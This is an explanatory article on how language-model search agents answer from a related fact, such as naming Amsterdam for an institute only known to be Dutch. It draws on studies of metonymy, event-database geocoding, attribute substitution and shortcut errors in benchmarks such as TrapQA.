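# Answering from a related fact: how language-model agents take a proxy, such as a capital city, for the location asked for

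## What it means to answer from a related fact

A search agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) with access to a search engine. It answers a question by running searches and opening web pages, usually over several steps. OpenAI, Google and others offer such agents under names like "deep research". Some of their wrong answers come from searches that found nothing useful, and some from pages that contained false information. Others start from a true fact about something close to what the user asked. For example, when asked where an institute has its office, an agent reads that the institute is Dutch and answers "Amsterdam". The institute is Dutch, but nothing in the search places it in Amsterdam.

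No published study appears to have directly measured search agents' substitution of a capital city for the location asked for. Researchers have measured errors that include it, such as attaching a fact to the wrong entity, and similar errors in models that do not search. Most of the available numbers therefore cover a wider or narrower set of errors than the case of the Dutch institute, so they are useful only with fairly exact definitions.

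### One question, step by step

The Veldmaat Institute, an invented organisation, has its only office in Utrecht. A user asks an agent which city the office is in.

Most agents work in a loop. The model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result as text, and reasons again. *RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pair of tools. The search tool sends a query to Google and returns five results, each with a page title, an address and a snippet of text. The visit tool takes one or more addresses and a goal in words, such as "find the location of the office". It fetches the pages, keeps the main text and passes it to a second language model, which summarizes the parts relevant to the goal. For some agents the tool returns only this summary, so the model that answers never receives the page. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another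 tool call. The full record of reasoning, tool calls, results and answer is called the agent's trajectory.

For the Veldmaat question, an agent might search for the institute's name and the word "office" and find a snippet containing the phrase "a Dutch institute for soil research". It opens the page, which has a history, a staff list and some project descriptions but no address. The only relevant point in the summary it gets back is that the institute is Dutch. The agent could look for the city on a contact page or in the Dutch trade register, or it could reply that the institute appears to be in the Netherlands and that it found no city. Instead it picks the city most readily associated with the country, writes that the institute has its office in Amsterdam, and cites the page.

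### Target facts and their neighbours

Databases of general knowledge often store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example (Paris, capital of, France). A factual question supplies part of such a triple and asks for the rest. It also fixes a time, if only by using the present tense, and a granularity, which is the level of detail the answer should have. The target fact is the fact the question asks for, with its subject, relation, time and granularity all fixed. In the running example, the subject is the Veldmaat Institute, the relation is "has its office in", the time is now and the granularity is a city.

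Granularity is easy to overlook because a coarser answer can still be true. Yona and colleagues point out that "Barbican Centre", "London" and "UK" are all correct answers when someone asks for the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, though each is less informative than the last. "The Netherlands" would likewise be a true but incomplete reply to the Veldmaat question. A model goes wrong when it knows only the coarse fact but supplies a finer one. In December 2023 Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times for Mark Bils's birth date, and the replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year was right. The model had no access to search, so the example concerns recall alone, but it shows the same move from a coarse fact to an unsupported finer one.

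A neighbouring fact is a true fact that differs from the target fact in subject, relation, time or granularity. Each kind of difference invites its own wrong answer:

| What differs | Question | Neighbouring fact | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Where is the subsidiary's head office? | The parent company's head office is in Munich | Munich |
| Relation | Where does the novelist live? | The novelist's birthplace is Porto | Porto |
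| Time | Where is the firm's office this year? | Last year the firm's office was in Leeds | Leeds |
| Granularity | In which city is the institute's office? | The institute's office is in the Netherlands | Amsterdam |

Munich, Porto and Leeds come directly from the neighbouring fact, but for Amsterdam that fact gives only a country, the Netherlands. The answer must be a city, so the agent adds from memory that Amsterdam is the capital. Both facts are true, but together they do not establish where the institute is. A "proxy" is a neighbouring fact, or an answer derived from one, that an agent uses in place of the target fact.

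Even the country in the bottom row can be a guess. The page in the example contains only the word "Dutch", and a Dutch institute may have its office abroad, as the Royal Netherlands Institute in Rome does. An agent that goes from "Dutch" to "in the Netherlands" to "in Amsterdam" has made two unsupported inferences. The first is easy to miss because it is very likely to be right.

Huang and Deng (2026) note in *CounterRefine* that near misses of this sort, such as a wrong year or a nearby entity, are simply wrong answers in short factual question answering. They argue that many such errors are failures of commitment, in which the system retrieves relevant material but still settles on the wrong answer. In their example, the system was asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, and its draft answer was Collin Roesler. A second search that included that name found a list of winners that gave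 Annick Bricaud as the 2018 recipient.

### When the evidence settles the question

Direct evidence is text that states the target fact or strictly implies it. Evidence is sufficient when it rules out all but one answer. It may be a single sentence or several passages taken together.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which builds a formal label on a similar idea, has an example very close to the Dutch institute. If a text says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it does not establish where Bob was born. If it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, then Bob was born there too. An agent may therefore infer an answer, and often must, but it matters whether the evidence rules out the other answers and, when it does not, how the agent presents the inference.

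Suppose the page had given an address in Utrecht and the user had asked for the country. "The Netherlands" would then be a strict implication, and an agent could state it flatly even if the word appeared nowhere on the page. (It would still need to know which Utrecht, since South Africa has a town of that name. Joren and colleagues make this point with a man who lives in Paris, which might be in France or in Texas, until a further sentence has him taking the train to Marseille.)

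With only the word "Dutch" to go on, the agent might instead write that it found no address and that Amsterdam is a guess. The guess may be poor, but the user can tell how far to trust it. Some systems are prompted to mark inferences this way. In the prompt they use to condense a finished trajectory, Zhu and colleagues instruct the model to label any inference "Inference" and explain it. The agent in the example makes the error at issue here by writing "Amsterdam", a probable inference, as though the page had contained it.

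Being the most probable location does not by itself justify an answer. Suppose four in ten Dutch research institutes had their offices in Amsterdam and no other city came close. Amsterdam would be the best single guess, but it would be wrong more often than right. At nine in ten it would be a good guess, but the user would still have reason to want to know that it was a guess. All evidence is arguably probabilistic, since even an address page may be out of date, and Joren and colleagues say only that the train to Marseille makes France "almost certain". The difference between sufficient evidence and a guess is therefore a matter of degree, but knowing that an institute is Dutch is far from enough to establish which city it is in.

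The definition also covers answers that happen to be correct. If the Veldmaat Institute had moved to Amsterdam, the agent would have reached the correct answer through the same faulty step, and a test that compares only final answers with a key would have counted it as a success.

### Errors that look similar

An agent can also invent an answer from nothing, as when it finds no page about the institute and writes "Rotterdam". *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term fabrication for any claim that the evidence an agent gathered does not support, which covers both "Rotterdam" and "Amsterdam". On 100 tasks, most of them chosen because they provoked such failures, between 10% and 15% of the claims made by six agents were fabrications. The paper's figure does not show how many of these began from a related fact. The difference matters a good deal to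 users, because an invented answer has no source behind it, while "Amsterdam" comes with a citation to a real page about the right institute in the right country, and a quick check of the link may well reassure them.

Relying on a false source is nearly the reverse of answering from a related fact. If a business directory wrongly lists the institute at an Amsterdam address, an agent that repeats the address has sufficient evidence for its answer, but the evidence is false. Joren and colleagues' definition explicitly allows sufficient evidence to be false. Checking the source would help in this case, but not with the original page, where every sentence is true. An old page can be either kind of source. If it is undated and presents last year's address as current, it is a false source, but if it carries its date, it gives a true related fact about last year.

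Some questions do not specify a single target fact. "Where is Veldmaat?" might ask for a country, a city or a street, and two organisations might share the name. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared researchers' first questions to an agent with their later versions. In 45% of 176 pairs, the first version lacked some limit of scope, such as a time, a place or a population. When the team removed such details from test questions, three agents wrote answers that met the original need less well. For the two agents whose citations the team could check, the cited documents still supported the claims about as well as before. In *InteractComp* (2025), agents scored only around 6–14% on ambiguous questions that call for clarification from the user. An agent should ask in such cases. Asking would not help with the Veldmaat question that names one institute and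 requests a city, because there the agent lacks evidence.

These distinctions matter for interpreting the closest available count. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed trajectories from eight agents, excluded those with ambiguous questions, and labelled each failure with its earliest cause. They labelled 141 of them, about 11%, "entity-relation misbinding", meaning that the agent found a relevant and possibly correct fact but attached it to the wrong entity, relation, role, time or answer slot. Munich, Porto and Leeds would all belong in this category.

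The Amsterdam case might not be among the 141 cases of misattached facts. An annotator could file it under "search coverage gap", which has 284 trajectories, because the agent never looked for a contact page. Another possible label is "unsupported answer", because the city came from memory, but Liang and colleagues keep that label for failures that nothing else explains, and it has only 37. The 141 cases show that misattached facts are a regular cause of failure in search agents. They are not a count of proxies, because some involve other confusions, such as two people with the same name, and some proxies will have other labels.

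### A precedent in human judgement

Psychologists described a similar pattern in people well before search agents existed. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012), a chapter first published in 2002, called it attribute substitution. In his prize lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), Kahneman explains that a person who has to judge one attribute of something instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. One of his examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. The students had apparently used their satisfaction with dating, which was fresh in their minds, to answer the question about their lives as a whole. Kahneman stresses that people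 who do this are not confused about the question, but "simply fail to notice" that they are answering another one.

This description fits the Dutch institute rather well, since the substitute is related to the target and easier to reach, and the answer carries no sign of the exchange. But the model's error may have a different cause from the human one. People tend to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion, and language models show the same bias. In tests reported in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument that had a true conclusion but only 61% of the valid ones that had a false conclusion. The leading account of the human bias involves a fast, intuitive process and a slower, deliberate one. In the models, Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the bias to internal representations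 of "valid" and "true" that point in similar directions, so that adding one of them to the model's internal state could flip its judgement of the other. They tested logic puzzles rather than search, but their results show that a human bias can also appear in a model and need a separate explanation there.

The comparison with a student who has just been thinking about dates can fail for a simpler reason with a search agent, because the right city may be missing from the text the agent reads. The institute's page might have included the Utrecht address after all, and the summarising model might have dropped it. The agent would then have answered "Amsterdam" from a text that no longer mentioned Utrecht.

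## How a capital city comes to stand in for another place

In the Veldmaat example, the agent knew the country and guessed the city. Agents can also answer with a capital when the source text names several cities, because news and official writing mention capitals for many reasons unrelated to where something is or happened. A true sentence can lead an agent to the wrong city in at least four ways.

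### Four routes to the capital

In the simplest case, the agent starts from a country and answers with its capital. For example, a question asks for a foundation's city, a page says "The foundation is a Kenyan charity that trains nurses", and the agent answers "Nairobi". The word "Kenyan", like "Dutch", does not even establish which country the foundation is in. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation*, Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier (2018) sorted the 2,720 place names in 200 news articles, including adjectives like "Spanish", into literal names, which refer to a physical location, and associative names, which refer to something connected with it, such as a language, a citizen or a government. Associative names made up 46.5% of the total.

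A capital's name can also stand for a government. Linguists call this metonymy, the use of one thing's name for another thing closely associated with it. In "Moscow said it had opened an inquiry into the refinery fire", "Moscow" means the Russian government. The sentence doesn't give the fire's location, but a careless reader asked for it may answer "Moscow". Gritta and colleagues cite earlier estimates that around 15–20% of place mentions are metonymic, and they found 13.7% in their own articles. These figures also include other kinds of metonymy, such as the use of city names for sports teams in "Madrid plays Kiev today". The share among mentions of capitals may well be higher, but they did not count capitals separately. The estimates also depend on what annotators count as metonymy. Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution*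 that "Moscow opposed the sanctions" counts as literal in one standard dataset and as metonymic in another.

Older software handled metonymy badly. In June 2018 Gritta and colleagues gave six taggers, programs that label the names in a text as people, places or organisations, a sentence in which Turkey had shelled a city in Syria. Five of them labelled "Turkey" as a place, and the sixth gave it no label. The taggers seemed to label names by their usual meaning, regardless of context. Li and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise metonymy with the place name replaced by an X, so that it had to rely on the surrounding words. Hiding the name raised the larger BERT model's accuracy on all five of their location datasets, in one case from 91.3% to 94.4%. This presumably helped because a model trained on few examples otherwise learns to attach one reading to each name.

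A capital can also come from a dateline, the line at the head of a news report that gives the place where the journalist filed it. *Lost in Space* (Lee, Liu and Ward, 2016) discusses a report that opens "Beijing, Nov 19, 2011 (AFP)" and describes a strike by more than 7,000 factory workers. The factory was near Dongguan, in the southern province of Guangdong, but an automated database recorded the strike in Beijing. Deleting the first line of every report would only partly solve the problem, because the reporting location often appears further down. In another of the paper's examples, a member of parliament described clashes in the west of the Democratic Republic of Congo while "speaking to reporters in Kinshasa".

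The last route doesn't depend on a misreading. The sentence "Clashes broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo on Friday" contains no city name, but a database that maps every event must assign each one a point. If its designers chose the capital as the default, the database records the clashes as having happened in Kinshasa. A search agent faces the same problem when it has to fill in a form that requires a city.

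### How event databases came to favour capitals

The best counts of wrongly chosen capitals come from political science and predate today's language models. Since the 1990s, researchers have used programs to read news reports and record who did what to whom, and later where. Beieler (2016), who built a dataset this way, shows in *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* why the location is hard to get right. In the sentence "Speaking from the Rose Garden, President Obama denounced the Russian actions in Syria", the candidate locations are the Rose Garden, Syria and possibly Russia. Beieler argues that the denunciation should probably have no location.

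In *Using Machine-Coded Event Data for the Micro-Level Study of Political Violence* (2014), Hammond and Weidmann compared GDELT, a large automated database, with two hand-coded datasets. The overall match was mediocre, with major geographic bias at the local level.

Lee and colleagues give figures for particular capitals. They took 250 news reports of protests in China and 250 of fighting in Congo from the ICEWS database, and 250 of fighting in Syria from the Open Event Data Alliance. Human coders marked where the events had happened. About nine in ten articles named more than one place, and in the reports on China only 314 of the 614 place names were protest locations.

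ICEWS placed over 30 more protests in Beijing than the human coders did, and missed over 30 in Guangdong alone. In Congo it placed over 20 too many fights in Kinshasa and over 30 too few in North Kivu, a province in the far east of the country. With only 250 articles per country, these are large errors. For Syria, by contrast, the errors that Lee and colleagues list do not include a surplus in Damascus. The Alliance's system gave no location for 129 of the 250 articles and put a few events in places like Beirut, Illinois and Pennsylvania. A system's bias towards the capital therefore seems to depend on its rules and on the news it processes.

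According to Lee and colleagues, ICEWS picked the place name nearest to the verb describing the event. In the Dongguan report, the dateline came just before the words "went on strike", which they suspect is why the database recorded Beijing. The explanation is plausible but hard to check because ICEWS uses a proprietary, undocumented method to link events to places, as Halterman (2019) notes in *Geolocating Political Events in Text*.

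Sometimes the capital was simply another place the story mentioned. One report described textile workers who had blocked a railway line in Jiamusi, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. ICEWS recorded the protest as taking place in Beijing, which the report mentioned only as the destination of a delayed train and as the city where the national parliament was meeting.

### Judging each place name, and each event

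Both databases assumed that an article had one location. Lee and colleagues instead judged separately whether each place name in an article was a location of the event. For each name they recorded the words around it, how often the article mentioned it, and whether the sentences containing it had words about the event, such as "rally", or about reporting, such as "interview". They also replaced names, dates and numbers with general labels so that a program could recognise the same pattern in different articles. The dateline "BEIJING, Dec 3", for example, became a location followed by a month. This was the most common two-word pattern around wrong locations in one of their training sets.

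They trained three standard classifiers on two thirds of the articles and tested them on the rest. The table compares the best one with a method that accepts every place name as a location of the event.

| Reports | Accepting every place name | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in China | 51% correct | 75% correct |
| Fighting in Congo | 59% correct | 84% correct |
| Fighting in Syria | 57% correct | 75% correct |

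For the railway protest, the classifiers gave Beijing a probability of between 6% and 27% and Heilongjiang between 75% and 98%. Their errors no longer clustered in the capital. However, the method worked only at the province level, and it gave a place name the same label regardless of which event in the article a researcher was studying.

Halterman dealt with the second limitation by linking each event to its own location. In one of his examples, Turkish troops and their allies establish a foothold in the Syrian towns of Tadif and Al-Bab and launch an offensive on nearby Bza'a, according to "a spokesperson for Ankara". The foothold is linked to Tadif and Al-Bab, and the offensive to Bza'a. The sentence gives no location for the spokesperson's statement, and nothing it describes happened in Ankara. For a search agent, the user's question specifies the event, so "Where was the offensive?" and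 "Where did the troops gain a foothold?" need different answers from the same sentence.

Halterman and an assistant labelled about 8,000 sentences, marking a verb in each and any words that named where the event described by that verb took place. Halterman then trained a neural network that received both the sentence and the verb. Its precision (the share of the words it marked that were correct) was 0.85, and its recall (the share of the correct words that it marked) was 0.83. Choosing the place name nearest to the verb, much like the rule that Lee and colleagues describe for ICEWS, gave a precision of 0.29 and a recall of 0.25. The network still often failed to select the more specific place when the sentence named one.

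In 47% of Halterman's annotations, the sentence contained no location for the event. A system that had to name a place for every event would use a default, such as the capital, in these cases.

### Language models and humanitarian reports

Language models can now find place names in text and match them to locations without special training. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 467 English documents about humanitarian crises. A model first reads the text and lists the literal place names. The prompt explains what counts as literal mostly by example. "Paris pub" counts, while "a Jamaican", "US Supreme Court" and "She used to play for Cambridge" do not. An agent then takes each name with its surrounding text, searches GeoNames, a public database of places, and selects an entry.

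At the first step, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.82 for reproducing the whole name exactly. Some of its scores at this step may be too high, because an annotator had revised the reference labels by comparing them with its output. GPT-5, which marked the names inside a copy of the text, found 99% of the literal names at least in part, with a precision of 0.87. The team tested the second step on 969 place names from 47 documents. The agent selected exactly the right entry with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.69 and 0.59 for an older rule-based system.

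Literal and associative names were still hard to separate. When the team asked the agent to flag names that were not literal, it flagged 1,534, but the team removed only 205 after two people reviewed them. At the first step, 73% of the European places GPT-5 listed were wrong, compared with 17% of the African ones. Fewer than 2% of the true literal places were in Europe, so a few mistakes can change the 73% figure considerably. Still, reports on crises elsewhere plausibly mention European places mainly because donors and aid agencies are based there.

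It is unclear whether the agent still chooses capitals too often, because Cafferata and colleagues report its errors by continent and by national income but don't count capitals separately. Their prompt requires the agent to select the entry for the country, not a city, when the place is a country. Other instructions work against that rule by having the agent prefer towns when a text concerns health or education and always supply the closest entry it can find. In the one country-level mistake they print, the agent chose the state of Eastern Equatoria for "eastern South Sudan". That is too specific, but the capital, Juba, is in a different state.

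The breakdown by region could also hide the error, because it counts any answer within 161 kilometres of the right place as correct. Amsterdam is about 35 kilometres from Utrecht, so an agent that gave Amsterdam as the location of the Veldmaat Institute would be counted as correct.

### The missing measurement

It also seems that no published study has tested current language models that do not search by giving them a text that names only a country, asking for a city, and counting how often they answer with the capital. The closest results come from other tasks.

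The most similar study, *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025), tested ten models on 1,080 street-view photographs from South Korea, with equal numbers from Seoul, its satellite cities, regional centres such as Busan, and smaller places. In most of their errors, the models placed images from the satellite cities and regional centres in Seoul. They came within 20 kilometres of the right spot in 28–42% of cases with the image alone, and in 67–98% when a caption gave away the location or somewhere near it. The models were therefore most likely to choose the capital when the evidence was weak, as it is for an agent that has found only the word "Dutch".

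Seoul is both the capital and by far the largest city, so we can't tell from the Korean result whether models guess it because of its status or its size. In *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), models guessed the location of photographs from the ten most populous cities in each of six countries. They chose the larger cities too often, particularly in Brazil, Nigeria and Russia, and GPT-4o never named the Nigerian cities of Nnewi or Uyo. The largest cities in Brazil and Nigeria are São Paulo and Lagos, neither of which is the capital. Size or fame may therefore matter more than being the capital, and an agent asked for a Nigerian charity's location could well default to Lagos.

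There is also some evidence from text, but it concerns places that share a name and comes from a handful of prompts to GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The GDELT Project's undated *Generative AI Experiments* gave GPT-4 the sentences "He never left Ohio in his life. He went to school in Champaign." GPT-4 placed the school in Champaign, Illinois, which is better known than its namesake in Ohio. It chose Ohio when the text added that the man was born and died there, but went back to Illinois when the same sentences were reordered. A more recent study of ten language models, *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026), starts from the observation that models routinely fill in context that a question leaves out. But it measures which anonymous city profiles the models treat as typical, not which city they name for a country.

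### Why the proxy survives

Answering with the capital is often correct. Suppose a country has 100 research organisations and 60 of them are in the capital. An agent that always names the capital is right about 60 of them without opening a page.

Now suppose an agent searches first and finds the addresses of half the organisations in the capital and half of those elsewhere, which gives it 50 correct answers. It names the capital for the other 50 organisations, and 30 of them are there, so it finishes with 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Another agent searches equally well but says it does not know when it finds no address.

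| Agent | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the capital | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Searches, then names the capital | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Searches, then admits it does not know | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If a developer counts only correct answers, the agent that guesses scores much higher than the one that admits ignorance, but a user might prefer the one that admits ignorance. Each guess has a 60% chance of being right, so guessing is worse than giving no answer if a wrong city harms the user more than one and a half times as much as a right one helps. That could easily be true for someone about to send a legal notice or book a train.

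All 20 errors concern organisations outside the capital, so the agent is wrong about half of the 40 regional organisations and none of the 60 in the capital. Someone who asks mostly about regional organisations would therefore get correct answers far less often than the overall rate of 80%.

The 60% figure may not apply to the cases in which the agent has to guess. Organisations in the capital might be larger and have better websites, so that the agent finds addresses for 45 of the 60 there but only 5 of the 40 elsewhere. Only 15 of the remaining 50 organisations are then in the capital, so guessing the capital is right only 30% of the time. The share could also be higher than 60%, if writers tend to leave out the city when it is the obvious one. The overall share alone isn't enough to work out which is the case.

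### Institutions outside the capital

The guess ought to be safest for national institutions, since governments tend to put them in the capital. Even there it fails in some prominent cases:

| Institution | Where it sits | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court | Karlsruhe | Berlin |
| The Czech Constitutional Court | Brno | Prague |
| The Dutch government and parliament | The Hague | Amsterdam |
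| Bolivia's government and parliament | La Paz | Sucre |

Germany's five other highest federal courts also have their main seats outside Berlin, in Karlsruhe, Leipzig, Munich, Erfurt and Kassel, so an agent that assumed they were in the capital would be wrong about all five. The Czech Republic's Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court are also in Brno.

Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, and the highest courts sit there, but many people think of La Paz as the capital because the president and parliament are there. An agent that assumes all national institutions are in one of these cities will misplace either the ministries or the courts. South Africa divides the role of capital among Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein, but its Constitutional Court is in Johannesburg.

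In some of these countries, metonymy would help an agent find the right city. Journalists use "The Hague" for the Dutch government and German newspapers use "Karlsruhe" for the constitutional court, and both names give the institution's actual location. An agent that assumed a Dutch ministry was in the capital would wrongly answer Amsterdam.

Current models probably get most of these famous cases right from memory, because many texts mention the German court and Karlsruhe together. For a small soil institute in Utrecht, there may be hardly any text that names its city, but plenty that links the Netherlands with Amsterdam.

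## How associations learned in training favour the related answer

If two things often appear together in a language model's training text, the model becomes likely to continue one with the other, sometimes regardless of what the sentence is about. As Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", though Adam Doe could be anyone, because "London" often follows "was born in" in the training text.

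Habits like this also produce correct answers. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completes correctly and that researchers have used to study how models recall facts. They found that the model had probably relied on a surface cue, such as how a person's name sounds, for 510 of them, and that 365 were so obscure that it had probably not memorised them. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has stored the fact. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may lack the fact or may have it but follow a stronger association.

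### Keys, tasks and shortcuts

Hu, Tong and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), which presents a mathematical model of the error and a test called TrapQA. In one question, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The description fits both men until the last sentence, which adds that this scientist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The answer is Fermi, but some models choose Einstein, whose name appears with special relativity in nearly every text on the subject.

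In the mathematical model, answering has three steps. The language model picks up a "key", which is a noticeable feature of the prompt. The key calls up a "task", such as a relation to look up or a kind of choice to make, and the task leads to an answer. A prompt can activate several pairs of key and task at once, so the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the pairs:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

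Here z is the prompt, y an answer, k a key and t a task. The first factor is the weight of a pair (k, t) given the prompt, and the second is the probability that the pair leads to y. Each pair also has a starting weight, π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k), which depends only on the training text. It is the key's frequency multiplied by how often the task accompanies that key.

Now suppose that only two pairs matter: a shortcut pair S, which leads to Einstein, and a correct pair C, which leads to Fermi. Under a few assumptions, Hu and colleagues prove that

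P(Einstein | z) / P(Fermi | z) ≳ [π(S) / π(C)] × [a(S) / a(C)]

where a(S) and a(C) are the probabilities that each pair leads to its own answer, and ≳ means "is roughly at least". They assume that a(S) is no smaller than a(C), so the more frequent pair wins. If S is three times as frequent as C and each pair always leads to its own answer, the model gives Einstein a probability of 75% and Fermi 25%.

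The imbalance can lie in the keys or in the tasks. Hu and colleagues illustrate an imbalance in the keys with the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because text so often links short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. In the Fermi question, they argue, the model identifies the right topic but retrieves the wrong relation, the one between special relativity and the man who formulated it.

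They measure the size of the error by comparing the model's probabilities with those of an ideal predictor, Q:

loss(z) = ½ Σ |P(y | z) − Q(y | z)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. The loss is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the model gives the shortcut answer γ more probability than the correct one, and the ideal predictor gives the correct answer γ′ more probability than the shortcut, the loss is at least ½(γ + γ′). In the example with 75% and 25%, γ is 0.5. The ideal predictor would give Fermi a probability of 1, so γ′ is 1 and the loss is at least 0.75.

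The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. Under that assumption the words "did not" have no effect, so frequency decides the answer. Hu and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each pair by up to some factor B. The shortcut is then still certain to win if its starting advantage is greater than B². If B is 10, the shortcut pair must be more than 100 times as frequent as the correct pair for this guarantee to hold. The imbalance may not be that large for Einstein and Fermi, but it could easily be many thousands to one for an institute as obscure as Veldmaat.

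The theory, however, fits only those versions of the Veldmaat error in which an ideal predictor would prefer the correct answer. If the only clue is the word "Dutch", even an ideal predictor might rank Amsterdam first because it is the most probable city. The theory fits an agent that has the Utrecht address, in memory or on the page, and still answers "Amsterdam".

### The TrapQA results

For the first part of the test, Hu and colleagues took 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and selected pairs with very similar profiles. Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both members of each pair, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Filtering left 2,925 questions. In one version the model gets only the two names and the description, and in the other it also gets both profiles. It can't search in either version.

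In separate conversations, the team asked the model about the deciding fact for each scientist. For a question about Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten, for example, they asked whether each man had received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The last column of the table gives the share of names-only errors where the model answered both checks correctly.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Errors with both facts right |
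|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 only a little, while Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini's low error rates may be partly due to its role in writing the questions. All four models are now some way behind the best, but Hu and colleagues show on their project page that a somewhat later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, also chose Einstein over Fermi.

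The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday choices in which a tempting option conflicts with something in the scenario. In one, a supervisor is waiting at an inspection pad to photograph the front bumper of a shuttle bus, and the user asks whether to drive the bus there or walk. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek, without reasoning, 36.4%. Missing knowledge can hardly explain these errors, because the prompt gives every fact needed beyond common sense. A few of the official answers are debatable, such as the one on whether to tap a lighting operator on the shoulder during a live show or send a headset message.

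### How much the models knew

Hu and colleagues conclude that many of the errors about scientists are not simply due to missing facts. The last column of the table supports this, but the support may be weaker than it seems because the checks are yes-or-no questions, which a model that lacks the fact can still answer correctly by guessing.

We can make a rough allowance for luck by assuming that half of all guesses are right. Errors where the model knew one fact and guessed the other would then include about as many lucky guesses as unlucky ones, and the unlucky ones would appear as errors with only one fact right. Claude with low thinking made 424 errors with both facts right, 266 with one right and 9 with neither. Luck could account for about 257 of the 424, which leaves 167, or 24% of all its errors instead of 61%. The same calculation gives 14% for DeepSeek without reasoning and zero for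 Claude with high thinking. Gemini's share stays above half, but it made fewer than 100 errors in either setting.

This allowance may be too large. A model that has learned something false about a scientist will fail the check every time, so it has no lucky guesses to subtract. The true shares probably lie between the two sets of figures. Some models seem to choose the wrong person even when they have learned the relevant facts, but these cases may account for only a minority of their errors.

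The near-perfect scores with profiles don't settle the matter either, because a profile could help by reminding the model of a fact it already has or by supplying one it lacks.

According to the theory, frequency in the training text causes the errors, but the team could not inspect that text for these models. Instead, they scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. If the models simply favoured the more famous name, errors would be more common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they were less common in all eight settings. With low thinking, Claude's error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% otherwise.

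Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut is a link between a person and something specific, such as an award or a university. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Models may instead have learned more about famous people, which would make those people easier to rule out. If the inference is right, Amsterdam's advantage in the Veldmaat case would come more from its specific link with the Netherlands than from its general fame.

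### From "Dutch" to "Amsterdam"

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, studied how such a link comes to determine the answer inside smaller models. One model completed the sentence "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". When the researchers first added the unrelated statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic, the answer changed to "Japanese".

According to Cheng and colleagues, the unfinished sentence calls for a class of answer, in this case a language, and the model uses a feature from the surrounding text to select a member of that class. They call this class-based misgeneralisation. A Honda Civic has a type, a year and a country of origin, but only the country, Japan, leads to a language.

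The team combined about 27,600 unfinished sentences with 3,900 unrelated statements each, which made 106 million prompts. With these statements added, the accuracy of Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. But 38.3% of its answers changed, often from one wrong answer to another. In about a quarter of all cases, its top answer was one that the unrelated statement had introduced. The team checked 500 answers that had entered the models' top three in this way, and 71% belonged to the right class and drew on a recognisable feature of the statement.

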